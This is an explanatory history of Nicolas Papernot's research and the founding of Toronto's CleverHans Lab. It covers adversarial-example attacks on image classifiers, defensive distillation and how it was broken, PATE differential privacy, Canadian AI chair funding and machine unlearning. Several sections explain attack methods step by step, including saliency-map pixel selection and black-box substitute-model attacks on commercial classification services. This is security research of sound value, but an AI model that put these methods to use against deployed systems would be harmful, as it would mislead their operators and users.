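# How Nicolas Papernot came to found the CleverHans Lab, and how the lab developed

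## Papernot's doctorate at Penn State and the CleverHans library

The CleverHans Lab is a research group in Toronto that works on the security and privacy of machine learning. Its leader, Nicolas Papernot, is a professor at the University of Toronto and a faculty member of the Vector Institute, an AI institute in the same city. In *Our mission*, the lab's members describe their broader question as what makes a machine learning system trustworthy. The lab's name and much of the research behind it date from Papernot's doctorate at Pennsylvania State University (Penn State).

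### Some terms

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as the label "stop sign". Training means adjusting the parameters over many examples with known answers until the model makes few errors on them. The trained model's parameters then stay fixed.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a trained model get it wrong. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) shows two photographs of a stop sign that look the same to a person, although a neural network classifies the second as a yield sign. The alteration must not change the correct answer. Painting a yield symbol over the stop sign does not count, because a good model should then answer "yield". An altered malware file must still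 run and do its damage.

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker can query the model but cannot see its parameters or its training data. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, a 2016 survey that Papernot co-wrote, uses the cryptographic term "oracle" for a model under black-box attack, since the attacker can submit any input and receive an answer.

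Differential privacy deals with another danger, that a model or a published statistic gives away facts about the people in the data. It is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a computation outputs. Take a computation M that involves some randomness, and two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

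Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, for instance, one person's record can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely than it would be without that record. The δ is a small allowance on top of this, and practitioners usually set it well below one divided by the number of people in the data. The inequality limits only what a person's own record adds, so a private study can still establish that smoking causes cancer, and so reveal something about a smoker who never took part. As a student, Papernot worked first on attacks on models and later on privacy, with the training method PATE.

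### From Lyon to Penn State

Papernot reached Penn State through a double master's programme with Ecole Centrale de Lyon, an engineering school in France. XPRIZE's short biography, *Nicolas Papernot*, dates both degrees to 2016. He stayed for a doctorate with Patrick McDaniel, whose field was phone and network security. McDaniel's curriculum vitae lists him as programme manager, from 2013 to 2018, of a cyber-security research alliance between Penn State and the US Army Research Laboratory. Ananthram Swami, a scientist at that laboratory, and Somesh Jha of the University of Wisconsin co-wrote Papernot's early papers on adversarial examples. The security training shows in the first of these papers, which sorts attackers by their possible goals and knowledge before presenting its own method of attack.

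In 2016 Papernot won a Google PhD Fellowship, for which McDaniel had nominated him. He was one of 39 recipients that year from North America, Europe and the Middle East, according to Penn State's *Computer science graduate student wins Google fellowship*. Google paid each fellow's tuition and a monthly stipend for two years, could choose to fund a third, and provided a mentor at the company. Papernot told the university that writing the proposal took more than a week of full-time work, on top of several months of research. The fellowship paid for the rest of his doctorate and tied him to Google, but he had already begun the research that made him known, and his two best-known papers of 2015 were public before he won it.

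He graduated in spring 2018. According to the University of Toronto, in his doctoral research he characterised the attack surface of machine learning systems, meaning the places where they can be attacked, and invented defences. He then spent a year as a research scientist at Google Brain before moving to Canada.

### Choosing which pixels to change

Before Papernot took up adversarial examples, Christian Szegedy and colleagues had shown that changes too small for a person to notice could change a network's answer. Ian Goodfellow had also devised the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the model's error. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) aimed to change only a few input features and get a particular wrong answer chosen by the attacker.

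Their attacker knows the network's structure and parameters but needs none of its training data. The attack uses what they call the forward derivative, a table that gives the rate at which each output class's score changes as each input feature changes (mathematicians call it the Jacobian matrix). They illustrate it with a toy network that has learned to compute the logical AND of two inputs after rounding them to 0 or 1. At inputs of 1 and 0.37, the network outputs 0.11, which correctly rounds to 0. At 1 and 0.43, it outputs 0.95, although the second input still rounds to 0 and the correct answer is still 0. The derivative is large in a narrow band around those points and small elsewhere, so an attacker who computes it can find where a small change to the input will most affect the output.

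For a real classifier, the attacker turns the table into an "adversarial saliency map", which gives every feature a score. Suppose raising a feature changes the target class's output at rate a and the sum of the other classes' outputs at rate b. If a is negative or b is positive, the feature's score is zero, since raising it would work against the attack. Otherwise its score is a × |b|. The attacker changes the features with the highest scores, recomputes the map, and repeats until the network gives the target answer or the changes reach a set limit.

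Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the team scored pixels in pairs. A pixel with a = 5 and b = 0.1 fails because it slightly helps the other classes, and one with a = −0.5 and b = −6 fails because it slightly hurts the target. If both change, their rates add up to a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, so the pair passes.

The team tested the attack on LeNet, a classic network for reading handwritten digits, using images from the standard MNIST collection. The attack made LeNet misread a digit as a chosen other digit in 97.10% of attempts and changed 4.02% of the features on average, about 32 of an image's 784 pixels. Each example took less than a second to make. The team saw no reason why larger networks should be harder to attack. But the computation needed to search over pairs grows quickly with image size, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*,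 could not run the attack on ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs, where each step would have taken roughly 2^36 operations.

### Attacking a model from the outside

An attacker is unlikely to know a model's parameters. Companies had begun to rent out classifiers over the internet, and their customers could see only the classifiers' outputs. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker who sees only these outputs can still fool the classifier.

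The attacker starts with a few inputs of the kind the target model classifies, queries the target for their labels, and trains a substitute model on the results. For each input, the attacker uses the substitute's Jacobian to find the direction in which its output changes fastest, then takes a small step that way to create a new input for the target to label. Each round doubles the training set. This procedure worked where random noise had failed as a source of queries, because it places queries near the boundaries between classes, where the substitute's agreement with the target matters most. Since the attacker knows the substitute's parameters, they can use ordinary white-box methods to make adversarial examples against it, then send those examples to the target.

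The attack then depends on transferability, the tendency of one model's errors to carry over to another. The substitute does not have to be accurate. Against MetaMind, an online deep learning service, the team started from 150 test images and trained a substitute that classified 81.20% of digits correctly, which is poor for MNIST. To rule out the objection that those images resembled the training data too closely, they also drew 100 digits by hand on a laptop trackpad. The substitute trained from these digits was only 67.00% accurate, but MetaMind's model still misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it.

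| Service | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Substitute | Adversarial examples misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | 94.97% | Neural network, from 150 test images | 84.24% |
| Amazon | 92.17% | Logistic regression, 800 queries | 96.19% |
| Google | 92% | Logistic regression, 800 queries | 88.94% |

The Amazon and Google results also show that the attack doesn't need a complex model, since logistic regression is much simpler than a neural network. With two refinements and 2,000 queries, the rate against Google rose to 97.72%.

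The team uploaded MNIST to each of the three companies' services, had each service train a classifier in the team's own account, and attacked those classifiers, not products the companies ran for their own purposes. They also told the companies. The changes to the images were fairly large, up to 0.3 for every pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, though the team judged the digits still readable. "Misclassified" here means any wrong answer. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* points out that an attacker working from outside finds it harder to steer a model to one particular wrong class. Still, this was a more realistic test than attacking a model of the team's own design, because they could not inspect or adjust the targets.

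A companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), extended the method to other types of substitute and target models, including support vector machines and decision trees, so keeping a model's parameters secret was evidently weak protection.

### Defensive distillation and its defeat

In November 2015, the same month as the saliency-map attack, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) also proposed a defence, called defensive distillation, in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. Ordinary distillation compresses a large network by training a smaller one on the large one's probabilities instead of the original labels. Defensive distillation keeps both networks the same size and uses the procedure to make the second one harder to fool.

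Defensive distillation uses the last step of a classifier, the softmax, which turns raw scores z into probabilities. With a temperature T, the probability of class i is exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), and a higher T gives flatter probabilities. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature and records its probabilities for every training image, perhaps 80% "seven" and 20% "one" for a sloppy 7. The defender then trains a second network on those soft labels at the same temperature, and sets T back to 1 when using it.

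Distillation reportedly cut the success rate of the saliency-map attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. The researchers attributed this to distillation smoothing the model. They measured gradients, the rates of change that attackers follow, and found that they had shrunk by a factor of up to 10^30. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, a report dated 19 July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

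That same month, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, broke defensive distillation. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explained the tiny gradients differently. A network trained at temperature 100 learns to produce raw scores about 100 times larger, to make up for the division by the temperature. Carlini and Wagner found that the average size of the scores rose from 5.8 in an ordinary network to 482 in a distilled one. With the temperature back at 1, scores that large push the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradients nearly vanish. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic the computer often rounds them to exactly zero, which leaves an attack that relies on gradients with nothing to follow.

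Carlini and Wagner fixed this by dividing the scores by T again before computing the gradients. With that and two other small changes to Papernot's own attack, they made the distilled network give their chosen wrong answer on 96.4% of images, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time against an undefended network. They conceded that the comparison was a little unfair, since they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but the results showed no sign that distillation offered any protection.

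Their longer paper, in August, introduced three new attacks, each of which keeps a different measure of change small: the number of altered pixels, the overall distance between the two images, or the largest change to any one pixel. All three succeeded against distilled networks on every image tested. On MNIST, the first had to alter 19 pixels on average, against 16 for an ordinary network, so the defence added little protection. Dividing by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work against distilled networks, so Papernot and McDaniel's July result stood, and Carlini and Wagner admitted that they could not explain it.

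Papernot also found distillation vulnerable in his own black-box work. In the version of the paper for an April 2017 conference, he and his colleagues reported that the fast gradient sign method failed when aimed directly at a distilled model but succeeded when they used a substitute model to craft the attack, whatever the distillation temperature. They classed distillation as "gradient masking", their term for defences that hide the useful gradients but leave the model's errors in place. Adversarial training, a rival defence, did better in the same tests, provided the defender trained on large enough changes to the inputs. A network trained on adversarial examples of strength 0.15 misclassified 38.54% of black-box examples of strength 0.3, and training at 0.3 cut that to 1.31%.

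Papernot returned to the idea in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), which he worked on as a Google fellow. But in July 2018 Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot wrote that few strong countermeasures existed for the many known attacks, and they suggested tools that verify a model's behaviour as the way out of the arms race.

### The library

The distillation episode illustrates the problem that the CleverHans library addressed. When a defence scores well against an attack, the model may be robust, or the attack may be weak or badly programmed. In 2016 research groups mostly wrote their own attack code, so nobody could compare one paper's figures with another's. Goodfellow, Papernot and McDaniel made this argument in *cleverhans v0.1* (2016), the report of 3 October that came with the first release. They offered a shared set of reference implementations of attacks and adversarial training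 that anyone could use.

The maintainers ask users to name the release, the attack and every setting, because shared code helps only if people say exactly how they used it. A user might report, for example, "71.3% accuracy under the fast gradient method at strength 0.3, version 4.0.0". Carlini and Wagner were early users, and a later revision of their August paper uses the saliency-map attack from CleverHans, sped up fifty times, as the benchmark for their own.

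The number of authors grew quickly. The first report had three, and the citation in the documentation for CleverHans 1.0.0 lists five, including Reuben Feinman of the security company Symantec and Ryan Sheatsley, another of McDaniel's students. The citation for the 2018 report, on version 2.1.0, lists 25, with Carlini third. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, lists 130 people who have contributed code over the library's lifetime. Most contributed little, while Goodfellow and Papernot together made about half of the 2,476 recorded changes.

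CleverHans is named after Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to have learned arithmetic but was getting his correct answers by reading cues from the people around him. When he could not see their faces, he could not answer. Bob Sturm, a researcher on music and machine learning, had used the story in a talk about algorithms that seem to have learned a task but have picked up on something else. Goodfellow and Papernot applied it to models that score very well on test data resembling their training data but fail on other inputs, such as adversarial examples, roughly as the horse failed without his cues.

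Goodfellow and Papernot also started a blog under the same name. In *About*, they describe it as a place for news of the library and for ideas on security and privacy in machine learning that are not yet concrete enough for an academic paper. The blog gave Papernot, then a doctoral student, a public platform alongside one of the best-known researchers in deep learning. It also extended the CleverHans name beyond the software package some years before he had a lab.

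Work on the CleverHans library has nearly stopped, although its description calls it "under continual development" and lists the CleverHans Lab as its maintainer, succeeding Goodfellow and Papernot. The latest release, version 4.0.0, dates from 24 July 2021, according to the *cleverhans* page on Snyk, a company that checks software packages for security flaws. As of September 2025, Ecosyste.ms showed the last change to the code in April 2024 and 45 issues still open. People were still downloading the library about 1,700 times a month.

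## Google Brain, the Toronto offer and the Canada CIFAR AI Chair

Papernot's early papers on attacks came out of his work with McDaniel, but he did his best-known work on privacy at Google, where he spent time while a Penn State student on the company's fellowship. He and four Google colleagues, Martín Abadi, Úlfar Erlingsson, Ian Goodfellow and Kunal Talwar, devised Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), a method of training a model on sensitive data with differential privacy. Their paper won a best paper award at the 2017 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences.

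### How PATE works

A trained model can retain details of its training data. In 2015 Matt Fredrikson and colleagues recovered individual faces from an image classifier's training data by querying the classifier repeatedly and following its output probabilities. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, planned for a stronger attacker, one who can also read every parameter of the published model. Their answer was to publish only a model that has never had direct access to the sensitive data. A hospital with patient records, for example, would proceed as follows:

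1. The hospital splits the records into disjoint parts, so that each record falls into only one part.
2. It trains a separate model, called a teacher, on each part, with any training method it likes.
3. It gives the teachers a new input that is not sensitive. Each teacher votes for a label, and the hospital adds random noise to the vote counts.
4. It releases the label with the highest noisy count, and keeps the counts and the teachers secret.
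5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 for a limited number of public inputs, trains a "student" model on those inputs and labels, and publishes the student.

As a formula, the released label for an input x is

f(x) = argmaxⱼ { nⱼ(x) + Lap(1/γ) }.

Here nⱼ(x) is the number of teachers that vote for label j, and argmax picks the label with the largest total. Lap(1/γ) is a fresh random number from a Laplace distribution centred on zero, with an average size of 1/γ. A smaller γ means more noise and therefore more privacy. One sentence in the paper has this backwards, but the theorem correctly states that each released label is (2γ, 0)-differentially private.

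Suppose 250 teachers choose between two labels, and γ is 0.05, as in the team's experiments. The noise on each count then averages 20 votes in size. It reverses a 240 to 10 vote about 0.003% of the time and a 130 to 120 vote 37.9% of the time.

If the hospital had left out one patient's record, at most one vote would change, because only one teacher trained on that record. The close vote might become 129 to 121, and the chance of a reversal would rise from 37.9% to 40.2%. This is a relative increase of about 6%, within the 10.5% that an ε of 0.1 allows. Someone who sees the label therefore learns very little about whether the patient's record was in the data. Without the noise, a single vote could settle a close result, and someone could infer that vote from the label.

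The student is necessary because every label the hospital releases reveals a little more about its records, so the hospital could not let the public query the teachers indefinitely. The teachers' parameters may also contain details of the records. The student is trained on only a fixed number of labels, and after that people can query it or inspect its parameters with no further loss of privacy.

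### Counting the privacy cost

A standard formula for adding up the privacy loss gives ε ≈ 5.80 for 100 labels at the team's noise level, and about 26 for 1,000. The team lowered these totals to 2.04 and 8.19 by taking the actual votes into account. When 240 of 250 teachers agree, one person's record can hardly affect the label, so that label adds much less privacy loss than the worst case. The team calculated the totals with the moments accountant, a method for tracking privacy loss that Abadi and others had introduced earlier in 2016.

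The value of ε depends on how far the teachers agree, which depends on the private data. The exact value therefore reveals something about that data and should not be published. The team described a way to add noise to ε but reported the values without it. They said the noise would have had a scale below 0.5 for the smaller total and below 1.0 for the larger.

### Accuracy and its price

The team tested PATE on MNIST's handwritten digits and the photographs in Street View House Numbers (SVHN). Splitting each dataset among 250 teachers left each teacher with little to learn from. On MNIST, individual teachers averaged 83.86% accuracy, while the noisy vote of all 250 was 93.18% accurate.

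The student did better still. It had 9,000 MNIST images, as few as 100 of them labelled, and learned the general structure of the digits from the unlabelled ones. The team used a generative adversarial network for this, a method invented by Goodfellow in which one network produces fake images and another learns to tell them from real ones. They warned that this might work less well on data such as medical records, whose categories were not designed to look different.

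| Data | Labels from teachers | ε | Student's accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 2.04 | 98.00% | 99.18% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 8.03 | 98.10% | 99.18% |
| SVHN | 500 | 5.04 | 82.72% | 92.80% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.66% | 92.80% |

On MNIST, using ten times as many labels roughly quadrupled ε and raised the students' accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, which is one image out of the 1,000 in the team's test. The extra labels helped much more on the house-number images.

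The MNIST result was a clear advance on the best earlier method, from Abadi and others at Google, which had reached 97% at ε = 8. The SVHN model was accurate, but its formal privacy guarantee was weak. Leaving δ aside, the MNIST model's ε of 2.04 allows one record to make an outcome up to about 7.7 times as likely, while the SVHN model's ε of 8.19 allows a factor of about 3,600. These are worst-case limits, and the team considered its analysis pessimistic because it assumes that changing one record could change a teacher's behaviour completely.

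PATE also needs suitable public inputs and enough sensitive data to train many teachers. The earlier Google method adds noise during training and needs no public data, but it works only with one family of training algorithms, while PATE works with any. *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (Abadi, Erlingsson and colleagues, 2017) reviewed both approaches in light of computer security principles from the 1970s. Papernot was a co-author, and a note on the first page lists him as a Google intern.

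### The 2018 follow-up

MNIST and SVHN are clean datasets with ten classes each. In *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018) adapted the method to larger, messier data by changing how it turns the teachers' votes into labels.

They first replaced the Laplace noise with Gaussian noise, which produces extreme values less often. When there are two labels and the leading one is ahead by four times the noise scale, the formulas in the two papers give a chance of picking the wrong label of about 2.7% with Laplace noise and about 0.2% with Gaussian noise. The difference matters more when there are many labels, because each one is another chance for a large noise value to put a wrong label first.

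The second change was to withhold a label when too few teachers voted for the same answer. Answering on a split vote causes the most privacy loss, and the answer is also the most likely to be wrong, so the student loses little by going without it. The developer adds noise to the top vote count and releases a label only if the result passes a threshold. This check must also be private, and it adds to the privacy loss on every query, so the noise is large and the filter is imprecise. With the MNIST settings, a threshold of 200 votes and noise of scale 150, the 240–10 vote in the earlier example would get an answer about 61% of the time and the 130–120 vote about 32%. A further refinement skips questions on which the student's prediction is already confident and matches the teachers' vote.

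With the first two changes, the MNIST student reached 98.5% accuracy at ε = 1.97. The SVHN student reached 91.6% at ε = 4.96, a much stronger privacy guarantee than before, though still not a tight one.

The harder test was Glyph, a Google collection of about 65 million training images of 150 symbols, drawn from more than 500,000 computer fonts. The team estimated that at least 10% of the images had wrong labels. They trained 5,000 teachers. The original voting method produced a student with 72.4% accuracy at ε = 4.3, and the full set of changes produced one with 73.2% at ε = 0.837. A model trained without privacy scored 82.2%, so privacy still reduced accuracy by nine percentage points on realistic data.

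Training 5,000 neural networks to produce one takes a lot of computation, which the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) lists as a drawback of PATE. The survey also describes later variants that give different people's data different levels of protection. It is less clear how widely companies use PATE. In a 2023 announcement, the University of Toronto credited Papernot with contributing to privacy methods that Google and others were deploying, but did not name the methods.

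### The offer, the year at Google and the appointments

When Papernot finished his doctorate in 2018, he already had an offer from the University of Toronto's electrical and computer engineering department. He deferred it to spend a year in California as a research scientist at Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group, as he explained in the University of Toronto's *Q&A — Meet Professor Nicolas Papernot* (2019). He continued his work on privacy there, in the group led by Erlingsson, his co-author on both PATE papers.

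The Canadian announcements came while he was still at Google. On 30 November 2018 the Vector Institute (2018) named him as one of five new faculty members. Vector was less than two years old and had tripled its founding faculty since March 2017. It listed the black-box attacks, PATE and the CleverHans library as his main work, all of which dated from his student years. It also credited PATE with making it easy for machine learning researchers to contribute to differential privacy research. Papernot and Goodfellow (2018) had described their work in very similar terms that April in *Privacy and machine learning*, a post on their blog, so this praise probably came from Papernot himself.

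Three days later, on 3 December, CIFAR (the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research) named the first 29 holders of its new Canada CIFAR AI Chair award. Eight were from the University of Toronto. In the university's article, *Eight U of T researchers named AI chairs*, Papernot is the only one of the eight without a post there yet. The article describes him as a Google Brain research scientist due to arrive in the fall of 2019, and he did start then. His CIFAR profile gives 2019 as the year of his appointment as a chair, probably because his term began when he took up the job, although CIFAR does not explain the date.

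### How the chair works

The chairs are the largest part of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which the federal government announced in its 2017 budget and chose CIFAR to run. The government gave the strategy $125 million, including $86.5 million for chairs (all sums here are in Canadian dollars). The aim was to keep AI researchers from leaving Canada. Mann (2018), in *CIFAR unveils first cohort of AI chairs*, reported that the strategy's planners were worried about American technology companies hiring them away.

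According to CIFAR's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a web page from September 2018, researchers cannot apply for a chair directly but must be nominated by one of three national institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal or Vector in Toronto. Nominees must be leaders in their field or, if early in their careers, show the potential to become leaders, and their research must fit the institute's priorities. In practice, an AI researcher coming to Toronto needed Vector's nomination, so Papernot's work on security and privacy had to fit Vector's priorities.

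An international committee then reviews the nominations. Shirley Tilghman, a former president of Princeton University, chaired the committee in 2018, and its members included Yann LeCun of Facebook, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Google Cloud, and Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind. Several reviewers worked for the kind of company that Canada was competing with for researchers. CIFAR gives final approval. Each award lasts five years.

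The first 29 chairs shared $30 million, according to CIFAR (2018). That averages about $1.03 million each, or roughly $207,000 a year over five years, but CIFAR did not announce Papernot's own amount. The group ranged from established professors to people at the start of their careers, like Papernot, and about half were taking their first faculty jobs in Canada.

Chairs can spend the money on graduate students, a supplement to their own salary, minor equipment, and costs such as travel and publication. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department that funds the strategy, examined one institute's spending from January 2019 to March 2021. It found that 42% had gone to graduate students' pay and training and 40% to professors' salary supplements (ISED, 2022). The evaluators took this as confirmation that much of the money supports students. If an average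 first-round award were split the same way, about $87,000 a year would go to students.

The original plan was for about 50 chairs. By May 2026 the programme had 143, according to Davidson (2026) in *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*. The $24 million announced that month covered 42 new and renewed chairs, or about $570,000 each, a little over half the average in the first round. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reported in 2026 that the current funding ends in 2031. CIFAR and the institutes had asked for another $186 million to extend the programme to 2036, but the government had not immediately agreed.

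### Why Toronto, and what the chair paid for

In the September 2019 interview, Papernot said he chose Toronto partly because the city, and Canada in general, was a leading centre for machine learning in both universities and industry. He also wanted to work with computer security researchers in his new department, such as David Lie, and had already started a project on privacy in healthcare with Marzyeh Ghassemi, a Vector colleague and also one of the first 29 chairs. He said the chair also gave him "the resources I need to start my lab and recruit talent".

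That is the most direct evidence of what the chair did for the lab, and he gave it while he was setting the lab up. He was speaking to his new employer's communications staff, so he had little reason to mention doubts or rival offers. He made a stronger claim when CIFAR renewed the chair in 2025. *New and returning AI talent at CIFAR* (Brooks, 2025) quotes him crediting his group's impact to his Vector faculty membership, which the CIFAR programme funded. Without it, he said, Canada would not have adequately supported his long-term research plans. He was answering a question from his funder about how its money had helped.

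The chair clearly helped pay for the lab, but whether it brought him to Canada is less certain. The University of Toronto's 2023 announcement describes him as recruited through the federal strategy. But the department made its offer before he left for Google, months before CIFAR named any chairs. Vector may have promised to nominate him at that stage, and he did not say in the interview when he learned of the award.

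The federal evaluators considered the same question for chairs in general. By March 2021 there were 105 chairs, of whom the programme counted 55 as recruited and 50 as retained. Of the 52 who answered a survey, 39 said they had considered similar positions abroad, either exclusively or alongside positions in Canada. The evaluators saw this as a sign that the programme was effective at attracting and keeping people. The answers show that these chairs had other options, but not that the award decided their choice. Interviewees told the evaluators that the influx of researchers would not have happened without the strategy.

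ISED warned that many of its interviewees helped run the programme or benefited directly from it, so their answers may have been too favourable. The survey and the evaluation as a whole may be biased in the same way, because the survey respondents held the chairs and the department was assessing its own spending. The evaluators also had trouble separating the effect of this money from that of other grants. Of the 51 respondents funded under the AI strategy, 43 also had money from Canada's three main research funding agencies.

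## The research directions the lab chose

Papernot had become known for attacks on a model's inputs, but his new lab's first large project dealt with training data. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) asked how a company can remove one person's records from a model that has already learned from them. They posted the paper in December 2019, a few months after Papernot arrived in Toronto. Six students wrote it with Papernot and David Lie, the security researcher he had hoped to work with. Papernot's homepage lists five of the six as joining the group that fall, and the CleverHans Lab still puts the paper first among its selected work.

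The lab continued to study attacks. In 2022, for example, Papernot co-wrote *Bad Characters*, about changes to text that are invisible to readers but fool language software. But the Vector Institute's profile of him lists other recent projects: model collapse, cryptographic auditing, private learning, proof-of-learning and machine unlearning. Most of these concern what happens during training and whether outsiders can check it.

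### Deleting data from a trained model

The motive for unlearning was legal. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data, and machine learning researchers often take this right to cover models trained on the data. Models can memorise parts of their training data, so a model may still contain personal data after a company erases the original record.

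Removing a record from a trained model is hard because each training step starts from the parameters produced by earlier steps, so the record affects every step after it is first used. Nobody has an efficient way to trace that effect. The sure way to remove the record is to train a new model without it, which is slow and expensive.

Bourtoule and colleagues set the same standard for any faster method. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. A method counts as unlearning only if training on a record and then removing it produces each possible model with the same probability as training without the record. Differential privacy does not meet this standard, because it limits a record's influence without removing it. Setting its privacy parameter, ε, to 0 would remove the influence, but the model could not learn anything.

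Their method is called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. Suppose a company has 100,000 records. It splits them at random into 20 shards of 5,000 and trains a separate model on each. The models then vote on new inputs, as in PATE but without the noise. When a customer asks for deletion, the company finds the shard that contains the customer's record and retrains only that shard's model on the other 4,999 records, which takes about a twentieth of the work of full retraining.

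Slicing reduces retraining a little further. The company divides each shard into, say, 50 slices of 100 records. It trains the shard's model on the first slice, then adds the others one at a time, training on all the slices so far and saving the parameters at each stage. If the customer's record is in slice 30, the company goes back to the parameters it saved after slice 29 and retrains from there without the record. The later stages use more data and take up most of the training time, so slicing cuts the average work by at most a third. By the paper's formula, one deletion in this example takes about 3.4% of the work of a full retraining on average, compared with 5% with sharding alone, but the company has to store 1,000 sets of parameters.

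### What SISA saves and what it costs

A company may prefer to process deletion requests in batches. Bourtoule and colleagues tested batches of about 0.003% of each dataset, with 20 shards and 50 slices. They estimated retraining time from the number of examples the models had to process again, after checking that training time is proportional to that number.

| Dataset | Deletions | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost |
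|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 percentage points |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 percentage points |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 percentage points |

The speed-ups are well below 20 because the requests in a batch fall in different shards. Eight random deletions hit about 7 of the 20 shards on average, and 39 hit about 17, so SISA then avoids little retraining. Once a batch has more than about three requests per shard, SISA takes as long as full retraining. The team argued that the range below that was still useful, citing a study of requests to Google that put deletions at around one in a million records.

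Accuracy drops sharply on ImageNet. The table gives top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and about 1,280 photographs of each, so with 20 shards each model trains on only about 64 per class. Averaging the models' confidence scores instead of counting votes recovered about four points.

Starting from a model already trained on public data helped more. The team took a network trained on ImageNet and adapted it to CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using 10 shards. The loss in accuracy fell to about four percentage points for the first guess and less than one point for the top five. The company can then quickly delete the data it added, but not the public images, because the original training on them did not use shards.

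Other researchers still build on SISA. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts it to remove an entire class of examples.

### Who checks the deletion

*Machine Unlearning* assumed that a company asked to delete someone's data would do so honestly. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) dropped that assumption in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* and asked how a company could prove that it had deleted the data.

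By then, unlearning methods were either exact or approximate. Exact methods, such as SISA, retrain without the data to be removed. Approximate methods adjust the existing parameters to bring them close to those that retraining would have produced, which takes much less computation. Researchers often judged an approximate method by how close its parameters came to those of a retrained model. Thudi and colleagues objected that different datasets can lead to the same parameters, so the parameters cannot show which data a model was trained on.

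Their reason is that different batches of examples can change a model in nearly the same way. At each training step, the computer takes a small batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the model's parameters, and applies the average. In a model with a single parameter, two examples that call for changes of 1 and 5 move the parameter by 3, and so do two examples that call for 2 and 4. A dishonest company could therefore replace every batch in its training log that contained the customer's data with another batch that gives nearly the same step. The new log would describe a run that never used the data but ended in the same model the company already had.

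Thudi and colleagues call this forging and compare it to building a Lego castle with bricks borrowed from friends. A builder who can paint one friend's brick to look like another's can keep the castle and deny having used the first friend's brick. The researchers proved that suitable substitutes exist under realistic assumptions and found approximate ones for standard models and datasets.

"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concluded that a company can claim only to have run a particular deletion procedure, and that outsiders must be able to audit how it ran. Unlearning, like differential privacy, is then a property of the procedure and not of the finished model. In SISA, retraining one shard does remove the record, but a log of the retraining does not prove that it happened.

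Later work suggests that forging is harder than the one-parameter example implies. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions about the data, a randomly drawn example has a vanishingly small chance of closely matching a given step. A match is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, but the result doesn't cover deliberately engineered data, which a dishonest company would have reason to use.

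Other work has dealt with the audit itself. In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022), Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, including Papernot, pointed out that no existing method let users audit a deletion, and set out to provide one. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a computation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs, and adds defences against two known ways of forging.

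### Unlearning in language models

SISA was built for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. Generative models produce new text or images, and *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that people now expect unlearning in these models to serve two different goals, removing the influence of certain training data and stopping certain outputs. Papernot wrote the paper with more than thirty researchers in machine learning, law and policy, and it appeared as a position paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

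Removing training data does not reliably stop a model from producing a particular output. A developer can retrain a model without someone's phone number, but the model has learned what phone numbers look like and may still produce that one. CommonCanvas, an image generator, can draw Mickey Mouse even though it was trained without in-copyright pictures of him. Its training data did include personal photographs in which he appeared. Removing more data makes such outputs less likely but may damage the model, and it is hard to know where to stop. For example, a developer who wants to remove Spiderman has to decide whether to also remove photographs of people in Spiderman costumes.

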